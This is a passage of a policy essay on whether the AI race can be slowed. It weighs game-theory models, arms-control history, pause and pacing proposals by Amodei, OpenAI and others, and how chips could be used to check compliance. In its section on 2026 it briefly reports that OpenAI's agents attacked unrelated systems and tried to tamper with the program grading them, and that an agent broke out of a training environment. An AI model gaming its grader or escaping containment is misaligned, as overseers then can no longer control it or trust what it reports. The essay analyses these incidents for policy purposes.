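| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final column is a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, and the order shows which of their arguments change a state's preference. Counting the risks of a race makes racing worse for everybody but changes nobody's choice, since 1 is still better than 0. Doubting the prize makes racing and restraint equally good when the rival holds back. Only the benefits of cooperation make a state strictly prefer restraint, and a person who thinks cooperation is impossible will not accept that those benefits exist.

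They could have made a stronger case. If the winner doesn't dominate the loser, losing is less harmful, so the payoff for holding back while a rival races should rise too. If it rose above 1, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

The paper's table still favours racing against a rival that is certain to race. The paper takes no position on what a state should do in that case, because it considers the case unrealistic. It argues that no state is bound to race, and that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. It cites three signs that no full race between states had begun by July 2025: governments spent modestly on frontier AI, researchers moved freely between countries, and anyone could download many advanced models. This evidence is about governments, so it gives little reassurance to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose nearest rivals are companies that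 are plainly competing.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the pessimists' case its most rigorous form, showing that the size of a shared catastrophe may have no effect on the decision to race. In a simplified example, winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves each side with a payoff of −D, whoever causes it. The winner can expect 0.8 − 0.2D and the loser −0.2D. The difference is 0.8 whether D is 1 or 1,000, because both sides suffer the catastrophe equally.

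Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which both sides deploy AI even though each expects to be worse off for it. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because launching becomes foolish under more conditions while the incentive to launch first stays the same. According to a shorter version of the argument, published by the Lowy Institute, no company would normally build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but a state in a race for world supremacy would.

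The catastrophe cancels out of the comparison between racing and holding back only if its probability doesn't depend on what a state does. Suppose instead that one state racing alone creates a 20 per cent risk, while two states racing create a 30 per cent risk and are equally likely to win. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and catastrophe −D, a state whose rival is racing can expect 0.35 − 0.3D if it races too and −0.2D if it holds back. Holding back is then better whenever the catastrophe is more than 3.5 times as bad as winning is good.

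Tan also assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. The paper contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which the two sides choose before the race begins and restraint can last if the danger is great enough. Tan's conclusion therefore depends on rivals refusing to stop, which the paper assumes but doesn't show. Even under that assumption, Tan finds two ways out of the race, making developers liable for the harm they risk and sharing the prize.

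### Battleships and missile defences

History offers some evidence on whether hostile powers can trust each other to hold back. In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. The American and Japanese navies each saw the other as its most likely enemy, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. At a conference in Washington, the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three powers build no large warships for ten years and scrap those under construction. He also proposed fixing the total tonnage of their fleets in the ratio 10:10:6, with Japan's fleet the smallest.

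The powers signed a treaty on those lines in February 1922, with France and Italy accepting smaller fleets. Japan accepted the lower figure because America and Britain agreed to limit the fortification of their bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan with the stronger position in its own region. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains that Hughes gave up little by agreeing to this, since he expected Congress to refuse the money anyway.

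The treaty capped the battleship fleets for about 14 years. It set no limit on the number of smaller warships, so the navies competed in cruisers (RGS History, 2015). In 1934 Japan, whose leaders were by then far more militaristic, announced that it would leave. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and within a year Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever built.

Like the naval race, the AI race involves a few rich rivals spending enormous sums out of fear of one another. But battleships took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch, and Japan could defend its home waters with three-fifths of America's tonnage. A country with three-fifths of its rival's computing power might not feel safe if it expected an intelligence explosion.

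In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defense, which was closer to a decisive advantage. A country that could shoot down every incoming missile could attack without fear of retaliation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, far too few to protect a whole country, and the two governments later cut this to one site.

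The treaty lasted 30 years, although the Soviet Union broke it by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. It lasted mainly because missile defences worked badly and an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. Each side could also check the other's radars and launch sites by satellite. The United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against smaller enemies such as North Korea.

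Pessimists can point out that this restraint followed an arms race instead of replacing one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how America first tried to preserve its nuclear lead. After that lead had gone, both sides kept adding more and larger weapons, and they negotiated only when the result had become unstable. The two powers also gave up a defence that neither could make work, whereas AI already works and earns money.

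Fujimoto and Benz repeat three more differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison set out: private companies lead in AI, software needs less visible infrastructure than weapons, and AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The point about infrastructure is weaker for frontier models, which depend on data centres large enough to see from space.

### Gene splicing and edited embryos

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. Researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. Funding agencies made such rules binding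 on the scientists they paid, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

The biologists stopped only some experiments, for a few months, and they knew what would end the pause. The field was small, and most of its members depended on public money. Genentech, the first company to build a large business on the technique, was not founded until 1976. AI companies have investors, customers and debts, so a call from respected scientists is much less likely to stop them. Asilomar is more useful as a guide to designing a pause, with a narrow scope and a way to resume work, than as evidence that AI companies would agree to one.

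It also did not restrain governments that worked in secret. While Western biologists were debating how to contain their bacteria, the Soviet Union was starting a hidden programme to use the new genetics in weapons, in breach of a treaty it had just signed.

Scientists and governments have been stricter about editing the human germline, which means changing embryos, eggs or sperm in ways that children inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese biologist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a court in China, where some people had expected the rules to be loosest, sentenced him to three years in prison. Rival laboratories did not rush to follow him.

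Holding back from editing human embryos meant giving up fairly little. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have doctors screen their embryos instead, and a few edited children would give no country a military advantage. Some start-ups have since raised money to develop the technique, so the restraint may not last. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the genetic engineering of humans only as a plausible case that the group has not investigated.

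The case also shows that a ban on superintelligence would have to achieve much more than the rule on embryos, which survived after one man broke it. AI Impacts points out that the harm from most technologies grows with the amount people use, while a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If one developer in a hundred ignored a ban on superintelligence, the result could be a disaster, even though the same level of compliance would be a success in genetics.

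### How often rivals have held back

Maas has collected about 160 possible examples, including these four, of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Many still need investigation. The list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because the weapons that states built are much better known than the ones they didn't build.

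A long list can mislead in the other direction, because some of the technologies were poor. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of petrol ones, but weak batteries must have had a lot to do with it. We also can't calculate a rate of success from a list of successes without a matching list of failures.

AI Impacts has studied three of its examples more closely. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet could be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year and might cost a thousandth as much, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Countries have also given up nuclear power stations, and medical ethics boards have blocked vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The group's main doubt about these cases is that the benefits would have been spread across the public, so perhaps no single company or government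 was strongly tempted, whereas an AI developer can charge for its product.

Maas concedes that AI lacks much of what made other technologies easier to restrain. It earns money at every stage of development, no single institution controls it, and in 2022 the public had no strong aversion to it. Public opinion has since changed. Ferguson reports that 76 per cent of Americans in a recent poll wanted AI regulated, and that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025.

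The hydrogen bomb is the best example for those who think racing is unavoidable. In October 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to build it, partly to set an example. President Truman overruled them three months later. The Soviet Union was already working on the idea, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design its bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. By the end of 1955 both countries had tested a hydrogen bomb.

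The atomic bomb shows that a project can continue after the reason for starting it is gone. American and refugee scientists began work on the bomb because they feared Hitler would get it first. By the end of 1944, it was clear that Germany was not close to building one. Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost everyone else stayed.

These cases show that rivals sometimes give up a tempting technology. But the most relevant cases are those in which hostile powers believed a technology was both workable and decisive, and the record of restraint there is much poorer. The best success, the missile-defence treaty, covered a technology that didn't work. Restraint in AI is therefore possible, but most of the examples make it look easier than it would be.

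### Whether belief in the race causes it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the argument for racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In this version of the security dilemma, American officials would drop safety rules because they think China is bound to race, and China would respond with a crash programme for superintelligence that would seem to prove them right.

In a model by Roussel and colleagues, states are more willing to race when they are sure that superintelligence is possible, and moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which pausing makes sense. If the model is right, a politician who announces that superintelligence is coming no matter what anyone does would encourage rivals to race for it.

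There is good evidence for the American half of the story. Belief in a race affected safety policy there, whether or not the belief was true. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on reviewing new AI models, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The weaker version he signed on 2 June only asks companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release.

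There is still no clear public sign that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. That supports the argument that the race is avoidable, but it also means that several years of American talk about a race have not yet provoked China into joining one, as some feared.

Showing that the talk had caused a race would require ruling out another explanation, which is that both countries are reacting to the same technical advances. China published its 2017 plan for AI two months after AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie. The program may have impressed Chinese officials more than anything said in Washington. Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations:

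- Chinese spending on general AI, or the share of chips set aside for it, rises after American declarations even when no important new model has appeared.
- Internal documents give American intentions as the reason for a decision.
- China slows some activity after America visibly slows the same one, or speeds up after America speeds up.

The last would be the most convincing. Fernández Domingos and Han found something like it among volunteers, who were more likely to take risks after a rival had done so. But the volunteers were playing for £2, so the result may not apply to governments. There are historical examples on both sides. America built missiles in response to a missile gap that did not exist, and the Soviet Union then tried to match them. But the Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman decided to pursue one, so American restraint would probably not have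 prevented a Soviet bomb.

### Unavoidable, unlikely to be avoided, or not worth avoiding

People who say the race can't be stopped may mean any of three things: that it is unavoidable, because nothing anyone does could prevent it; that it is unlikely to be avoided, because agreement is possible but the odds are poor; or that it is not worth avoiding, because the benefits of getting AI sooner, or of beating China, exceed the dangers of hurrying. Each claim needs different evidence, and someone losing the argument over one can easily switch to another.

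The American Enterprise Institute said a moratorium would help China, "delay innovation" and "empower bureaucracies". The last two objections would apply equally to a treaty that China kept perfectly, so they are reasons not to want restraint and have no bearing on whether it is possible.

One way to find out which claim a person holds is to ask what they would do if reliable inspectors reported that every rival had stopped. Someone who would also stop doubts only that rivals would stop, so better inspection might win them over. Someone who would carry on thinks the race is not worth avoiding, which can be a serious position. If AI will cure diseases, a five-year delay means that people will die whom it could have saved. Answering that position requires evidence about how dangerous AI is, and better inspection won't help.

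In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) challenged people who fear AI. If they expect a rival to build a machine that could destroy humanity, they can try to build a safer one first or try to stop anyone from building it. She thought the second option deserved at least some consideration. People can easily dismiss it without examining it if they start by calling the machine inevitable.

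The evidence supports "unlikely to be avoided" better than "unavoidable", and the difference matters in practice. Suppose an attempt to reach an agreement has a one-in-ten chance of success, and success would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 10. The attempt would then lower the overall risk by one percentage point, which is a great deal when the catastrophe could kill everyone.

Poor odds that other countries will stop are a good argument against stopping first, but a weak one against offering to stop only once they do. A country that stops first may lose its lead if the others don't follow. A conditional offer risks little more than diplomats' time, provided that the country making it can tell whether the others have stopped.

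## What the proposals would limit, for whom and for how long

A government must decide what it would stop before it can offer to stop if others do. "Slowing down AI" could mean not training larger models, keeping finished models off the market or buying fewer chips, and each would affect the race differently.

### Five questions for any proposal

Developers build a model in stages. They first pretrain it, which means having it predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. They then usually put it to work inside the company and release it to customers last. A limit can apply to any of these stages, or to the chips that all of them need. Five questions show what a proposal would do:

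1. What activity would it limit?
2. At what threshold would the limit apply, and how would anyone measure it?
3. Whom would it bind: one company, the companies of one country, or everyone?
4. What would start the limit and what would end it: a date, a condition or somebody's decision?
5. What would people do with the time?

### Three proposals for a halt

The open letter of March 2023 asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. But the letter gave no way to tell whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4, and laboratories could resume after six months whether or not the rules were ready. No leading developer adopted the pause.

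In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed it could be built safely and the public supported building it. The ban would not affect today's products. However, developers can't tell in advance how close a training run will bring them to superintelligence, so the ban gives them no clear point at which to stop. The institute also didn't say who would judge whether scientists agreed.

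Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, drafted a treaty in late 2025 under which member countries, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about twenty times as many, so the ban would end nearly all training at today's frontier. People could still use existing models.

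Such a threshold weakens over time, because better methods get more out of each operation. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, then after four years a run at the limit would achieve as much as one 16 times larger does now. The draft therefore needs its second restriction, on research that would bring superintelligence closer. Its authors accept that the treaty would give up useful AI and America's technological lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They think racing to build superintelligence would be worse, and they would keep the ban until developers could do so safely, however long that took.

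### What changed minds in 2026

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, but in September 2026 he gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to tamper with the program that graded them.

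The incident did little damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take control of computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this, but even without his forecast, the incident showed that a leading company had lost control of its agents for a time.

The evidence for faster progress was mixed at first. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all of their research by 2028. In a simple forecast, the nonprofit evaluator METR projects that AI will do more than 99 per cent of research tasks by 2032. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up in capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports stronger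 evidence from November, when METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

### Slower than what?

The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", would not itself limit anything. Its signers wanted the tools for pacing to be ready in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

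*The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes an exchange in which Dean Ball, who signed the letter, wrote that most signers he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". The slowdown is relative to the rate AI would reach if it did its own research without restraint. Someone who takes "slowdown" to mean fewer new models next year may be supporting, or opposing, something the signers never proposed.

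IFP has a similar view of pacing and frames it as an if-then rule. Analysts would first work out which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into safety research or spreading existing AI.

IFP doesn't say where the level should be. Its 23 recommendations are preparations, such as giving CAISI, the government's test centre, at least $84 million a year. IFP chose measures that would cost little or still be useful if AI never automates its own research. This makes them easier to accept, but none would slow anyone down yet. Encouragement may also be too weak to slow a company whose rival is a few weeks behind.

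The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, describes a much larger slowdown, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The research group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, described the plan to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. Research on aligning and controlling AI would continue throughout, according to *Executive summary*, an outside reader's summary of the plan.

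If the slowdown began at the start of 2027, developers would have to spread three years of progress over thirteen years, progressing at a little under a quarter of the pace they would otherwise have kept.

### From three steps to five principles

The three steps Amodei proposed in September differ mainly in whom they would bind. In the first, Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals do. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not specify a rate, and he ruled out halting training altogether.

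Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November and outlined an American law, while still calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, not only before release.
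- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block their release or training.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside each company.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- A company could not train or deploy a model beyond certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the plan would let states pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Testers could stop a dangerous model, but the waiting period would delay every major new model, including those that passed the tests.

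Lawmakers would have to define "significantly greater capabilities" in the rule on waiting, since a company could otherwise describe a new model as a minor update. They would also have to define what counts as improving future models. Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, while at the other extreme a model might build its successor without any human involvement. The rule has to draw a line somewhere between the two.

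### OpenAI's limit on capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people. Companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI says it suspended training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of a training environment.

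OpenAI favours perplexity as a measure, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that predicts perfectly has a perplexity of 1, and one that is as unsure, on average, as if choosing between two equally likely options has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually quote the logarithm, which is about 0.7 for a perplexity of 2. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in AI comes mostly from better prediction, so this score could give all developers a common scale.

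Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at log-perplexities between 0.68 and 0.7. He proposes that developers agree not to pass a limit until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Perplexity has several weaknesses on its own, and he would combine it with other measurements.

Prediction error per token is hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, in different ways. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 700 units. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's error is 0.7 per token. If the other divides it into 1,250, its model's error is 0.56 per token, and the model seems more advanced. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim,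 2026) warns that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than they are. Regulators could correct for the difference by measuring error per character on the same text.

Perplexity also measures only pretraining, and much progress happens later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between the two releases, which may have distorted the comparison. If the scores are roughly right, though, a cap set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, including its reasoning models.

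Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open-weight models that have the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch's index rose 52 per cent as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because developers would put more effort into post-training once they could no longer improve pretraining.

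### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What it would limit | Whom it would bind | When it would start and end | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At once, for at least six months | Writing shared safety rules |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Building superintelligence | Everyone | At once, until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public supports it | Reaching that agreement |
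| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | The United States, China and other members | When the treaty takes effect, until superintelligence can be safe | Learning to build it safely |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | If a slowdown becomes necessary | Building the tools for pacing |
| Plan A, July 2026 | The overall pace of development | The United States and China | Until about 2040 | Alignment research and preparing society |
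| IFP's recommendations, 2026 | Automated AI research above a level not yet set | American companies, with preparation for an agreement with China | When a company passes the level | Safety research and wider use of existing AI |
| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | The rate of unchecked progress, with no figure | Anthropic, then companies in democracies, then other countries | No dates | Alignment and safeguards |
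| Amodei's five principles, November 2026 | Using a new model to build the next, and passing capability thresholds without matching safety | American companies at or near the frontier | For perhaps 60 to 90 days after each major model, and at each threshold until safety catches up | Testing and safeguards |
| OpenAI's common limits, November 2026 | Capability, perhaps measured by perplexity | All frontier developers | At each threshold, until safeguards are adequate | Better ways to understand and monitor AI |

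### How much a waiting period would slow progress

Amodei's waiting period would initially last 60 to 90 days, so its effect can be estimated. Suppose each generation of models is twice as capable as the last and takes 3.6 months to build. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks models can complete was doubling about that often. If a wait of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, added about 2.5 months to each generation, capability would double every 6.1 months and grow about fourfold in a year instead of tenfold.

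This result assumes that each generation still brings exactly one doubling, that every generation is a big enough advance to trigger the wait, and that nobody makes progress on the next model during the wait. The last assumption is the least realistic, because researchers can plan experiments, prepare data and use their older models while the new one is off limits.

If work during the wait proceeds at half its normal speed, 75 days of waiting cost only about 37 days of progress. In general, the new doubling time is 3.6 months plus the wait multiplied by the share of work that stops:

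| Speed of work during the wait | Doubling time with a 14-day wait | Doubling time with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| No work | 4.1 months | 6.1 months |
| Half speed | 3.8 months | 4.8 months |
| Four-fifths speed | 3.7 months | 4.1 months |

METR's finding gives a rough idea of which row is realistic. If AI lets Anthropic improve its models nearly twice as fast, the company would still work at about half its current speed without AI, and faster than that with its older models. A 75-day wait would therefore probably lengthen the doubling time, but to less than 4.8 months.

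A company could also reduce the effect by making larger advances less often. If each generation brought two doublings and took 7.2 months, a full 75-day wait would lengthen the generation to 9.7 months, or 4.8 months per doubling. So the rule might encourage bigger jumps between models, which would leave safety researchers fewer intermediate models to study.

A fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. If AI could build each generation of models in a month, a 75-day wait during which work stopped would stretch that to about three and a half months. The rule is meant for this situation. It does more to prevent a sudden acceleration than to slow today's progress, provided that the older models can't do the same work nearly as fast.

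Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, starting when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it may still use the model for safety and security work. Even with no other progress in that time, the doubling time would rise only to 4.1 months. If progress continued at half speed, Anthropic would lose about a week of progress, roughly as long as Fable 5.2's public lead lasted. The company calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

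Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates the total delay this would produce. If six more generations would take AI beyond human control, six waits of 14 days would delay that moment by 84 days. Six waits of 75 days would delay it by 450 days, or about 15 months. That falls within the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk, but only if work stops completely during each wait. If work continued at half speed, the total delay would be about seven months with 75-day waits and six weeks with 14-day waits.

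Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should delay as long as it can, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's position makes sense only if it can do more good by staying near the front, and the figures show how little of its place there it has so far been willing to risk. Its larger sacrifice is a separate decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Parekh, Amodei himself notes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

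### Would progress pile up and then burst out?

Opponents of a pause warn about an overhang, a stock of chips and ideas that would build up during a halt and that developers would use all at once when it ended. If new chips allowed the largest training run to double in size every year, the first run after a three-year halt could be eight times as large as the last one before it. Developers would skip the models in between, where they might have noticed a problem while it was still small.

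The halt would not make AI more capable, since developers would have reached the same size by then without it. The danger is the sudden jump, which an agreement can reduce by lifting the limit in stages. A regulator could allow a run twice as large and study the result before allowing the next. The thresholds that Amodei and OpenAI propose would work this way, whereas the 2023 letter set no rules for resuming. But the letter asked for a pause of only six months, and at the same rate of growth the first run afterwards would have been about 1.4 times as large.

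Chips accumulate only if companies keep buying them, and a long ban on larger models would give companies less reason to do so. They could still use chips to serve customers, then switch them to training when the ban ended. An agreement that limits chips as well as training would leave companies with fewer chips to switch.

Ideas are harder to limit. Researchers who can't run large experiments will find it harder to learn which ideas work on large models, so ideas should accumulate more slowly than usual. But Ivanov's estimate suggests that under a cap on perplexity, post-training could keep improving at about half the normal overall pace. Developers could apply those improvements to a better-pretrained model as soon as the cap rose.

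An overhang is therefore a better reason to plan how a limit will end than to reject limits altogether. An overhang is most dangerous if an agreement collapses after several years, because then nobody can make developers proceed in stages. This risk is much greater for Plan A, which would hold back development for a decade, than for a wait of a few weeks.

### Is there a good use for the time?

A delay achieves little if researchers don't know how to use the time. Amodei himself raised this objection until models became capable enough to study. He likens research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

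Anthropic's recent delay gives a first indication of what a company can do in a few weeks. According to Parekh, the company moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, using its models for much of the search. This work is useful, but the number doesn't show how serious the problems were, and fixing them does more to protect a model from theft than to make it trustworthy.

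AI may also be able to do some of the alignment research. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models improved the result by 97 per cent and the people by 23 per cent. If this holds more widely, researchers could do far more safety research in a month of delay now than in 2023, as long as they may use the newest models. However, much alignment research lacks the kind of score that the models could try to raise in this project, and a model that deceives people can't be trusted to do the research unsupervised.

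Letting safety researchers use a new model also creates a loophole. A model that finds errors in training code or designs better experiments helps both safety and capability research, so a company under pressure could label capability work as safety work. Evaluators would need to see what the model was being used for as well as which team had requested it.

A proposal is more convincing if it names a result that developers must achieve before they continue, as Pachocki does when he asks for a new way to monitor models. Developers then have a reason to achieve it, because doing so lifts the limit. But researchers may fail, and the governments and companies involved would then have to decide whether to keep the limit indefinitely or go ahead without the safeguard.

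## Checking whether the parties comply

A government that offers to slow down if its rivals do needs a way to check whether they have, and for many of the rules under discussion no reliable way exists yet. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could not today verify compliance with a rule about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming, for example, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that the rules also covered.

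Little of that effort has begun. In August 2026 IFP estimated that barely 50 people in the world were working on technical verification, and that was an optimistic count. Five years from now is the end of 2031, but leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all of their companies' research by 2028. Any agreement made before the better methods are ready would have to rely on cruder ones.

### Why verification starts with chips

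AI developers need algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms and data are hard to track because an engineer can memorize an algorithm and take it to a rival, and copying data leaves the original in place. The chips that provide compute are easier to track because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies the main suppliers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need. China also makes some AI chips, so inspectors would need access to its factories too.

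Large collections of chips are also hard to overlook. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100 chips and uses 237 megawatts, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the site needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

A count of chips shows how much a developer could do, but not what it is doing or whether its models are safe, so most agreements would need other methods as well.

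### Registries, satellites and power meters

A chip registry would record each AI chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. Manufacturers would report what they shipped, owners would report each sale or move, and inspectors would compare the records with the chips in the racks. This would reveal whether new chips had disappeared on the way to a customer. It would miss chips sold before the registry began, unless their owners declared them, and gaming chips, if the agreement left them out. Harack and colleagues warn that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

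No international registry exists, but public information already identifies the owners of most frontier AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It has matched just 15 per cent to particular buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

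Satellites can photograph data centres without anyone's permission, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group already uses satellite pictures and news reports to find sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four smaller ones. This was one test, and intelligence agencies may do better. But satellite pictures can't show what the chips inside a building are computing. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one method among several.

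Electricity companies could look for data centres by checking which customers use a lot of power day and night. The companies already meter this use, but a foreign government would need their cooperation to see the records. The method works best for large sites, because the world has only between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a 0.1-megawatt site.

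### Inspectors in the data centre

Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that this could start immediately, since it needs permission and staff but no new technology. Inspections would catch false declarations and missing chips, but would miss undeclared sites unless the agreement also let inspectors demand entry to suspicious buildings at short notice.

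A person can't tell what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it. Under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), if inspectors can't be confident that chips are being used within the rules, the owner must switch them off, and the inspectors check that they stay off. This would work today, but it would also stop permitted uses of those chips. IFP warns that without better technology, an agreement to pace AI could turn into a pause.

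### Features built into chips

Servers at known locations could help to verify where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replied within 10 milliseconds could be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This would reveal that chips had been moved to another country, but not how their owner used them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes features that would limit how many chips an owner could connect.

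Some leading chips already have a related feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. If engineers designed a new feature, it would still take several years for chips with it to make up a large share of the total.

Trust is also an obstacle, because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. In August 2025 China accused Nvidia of putting backdoors, or hidden means of access, into its chips (Bruce Schneier's blog, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Whether or not the accusation was true, Beijing is unlikely to accept an American chip's report as proof of compliance.

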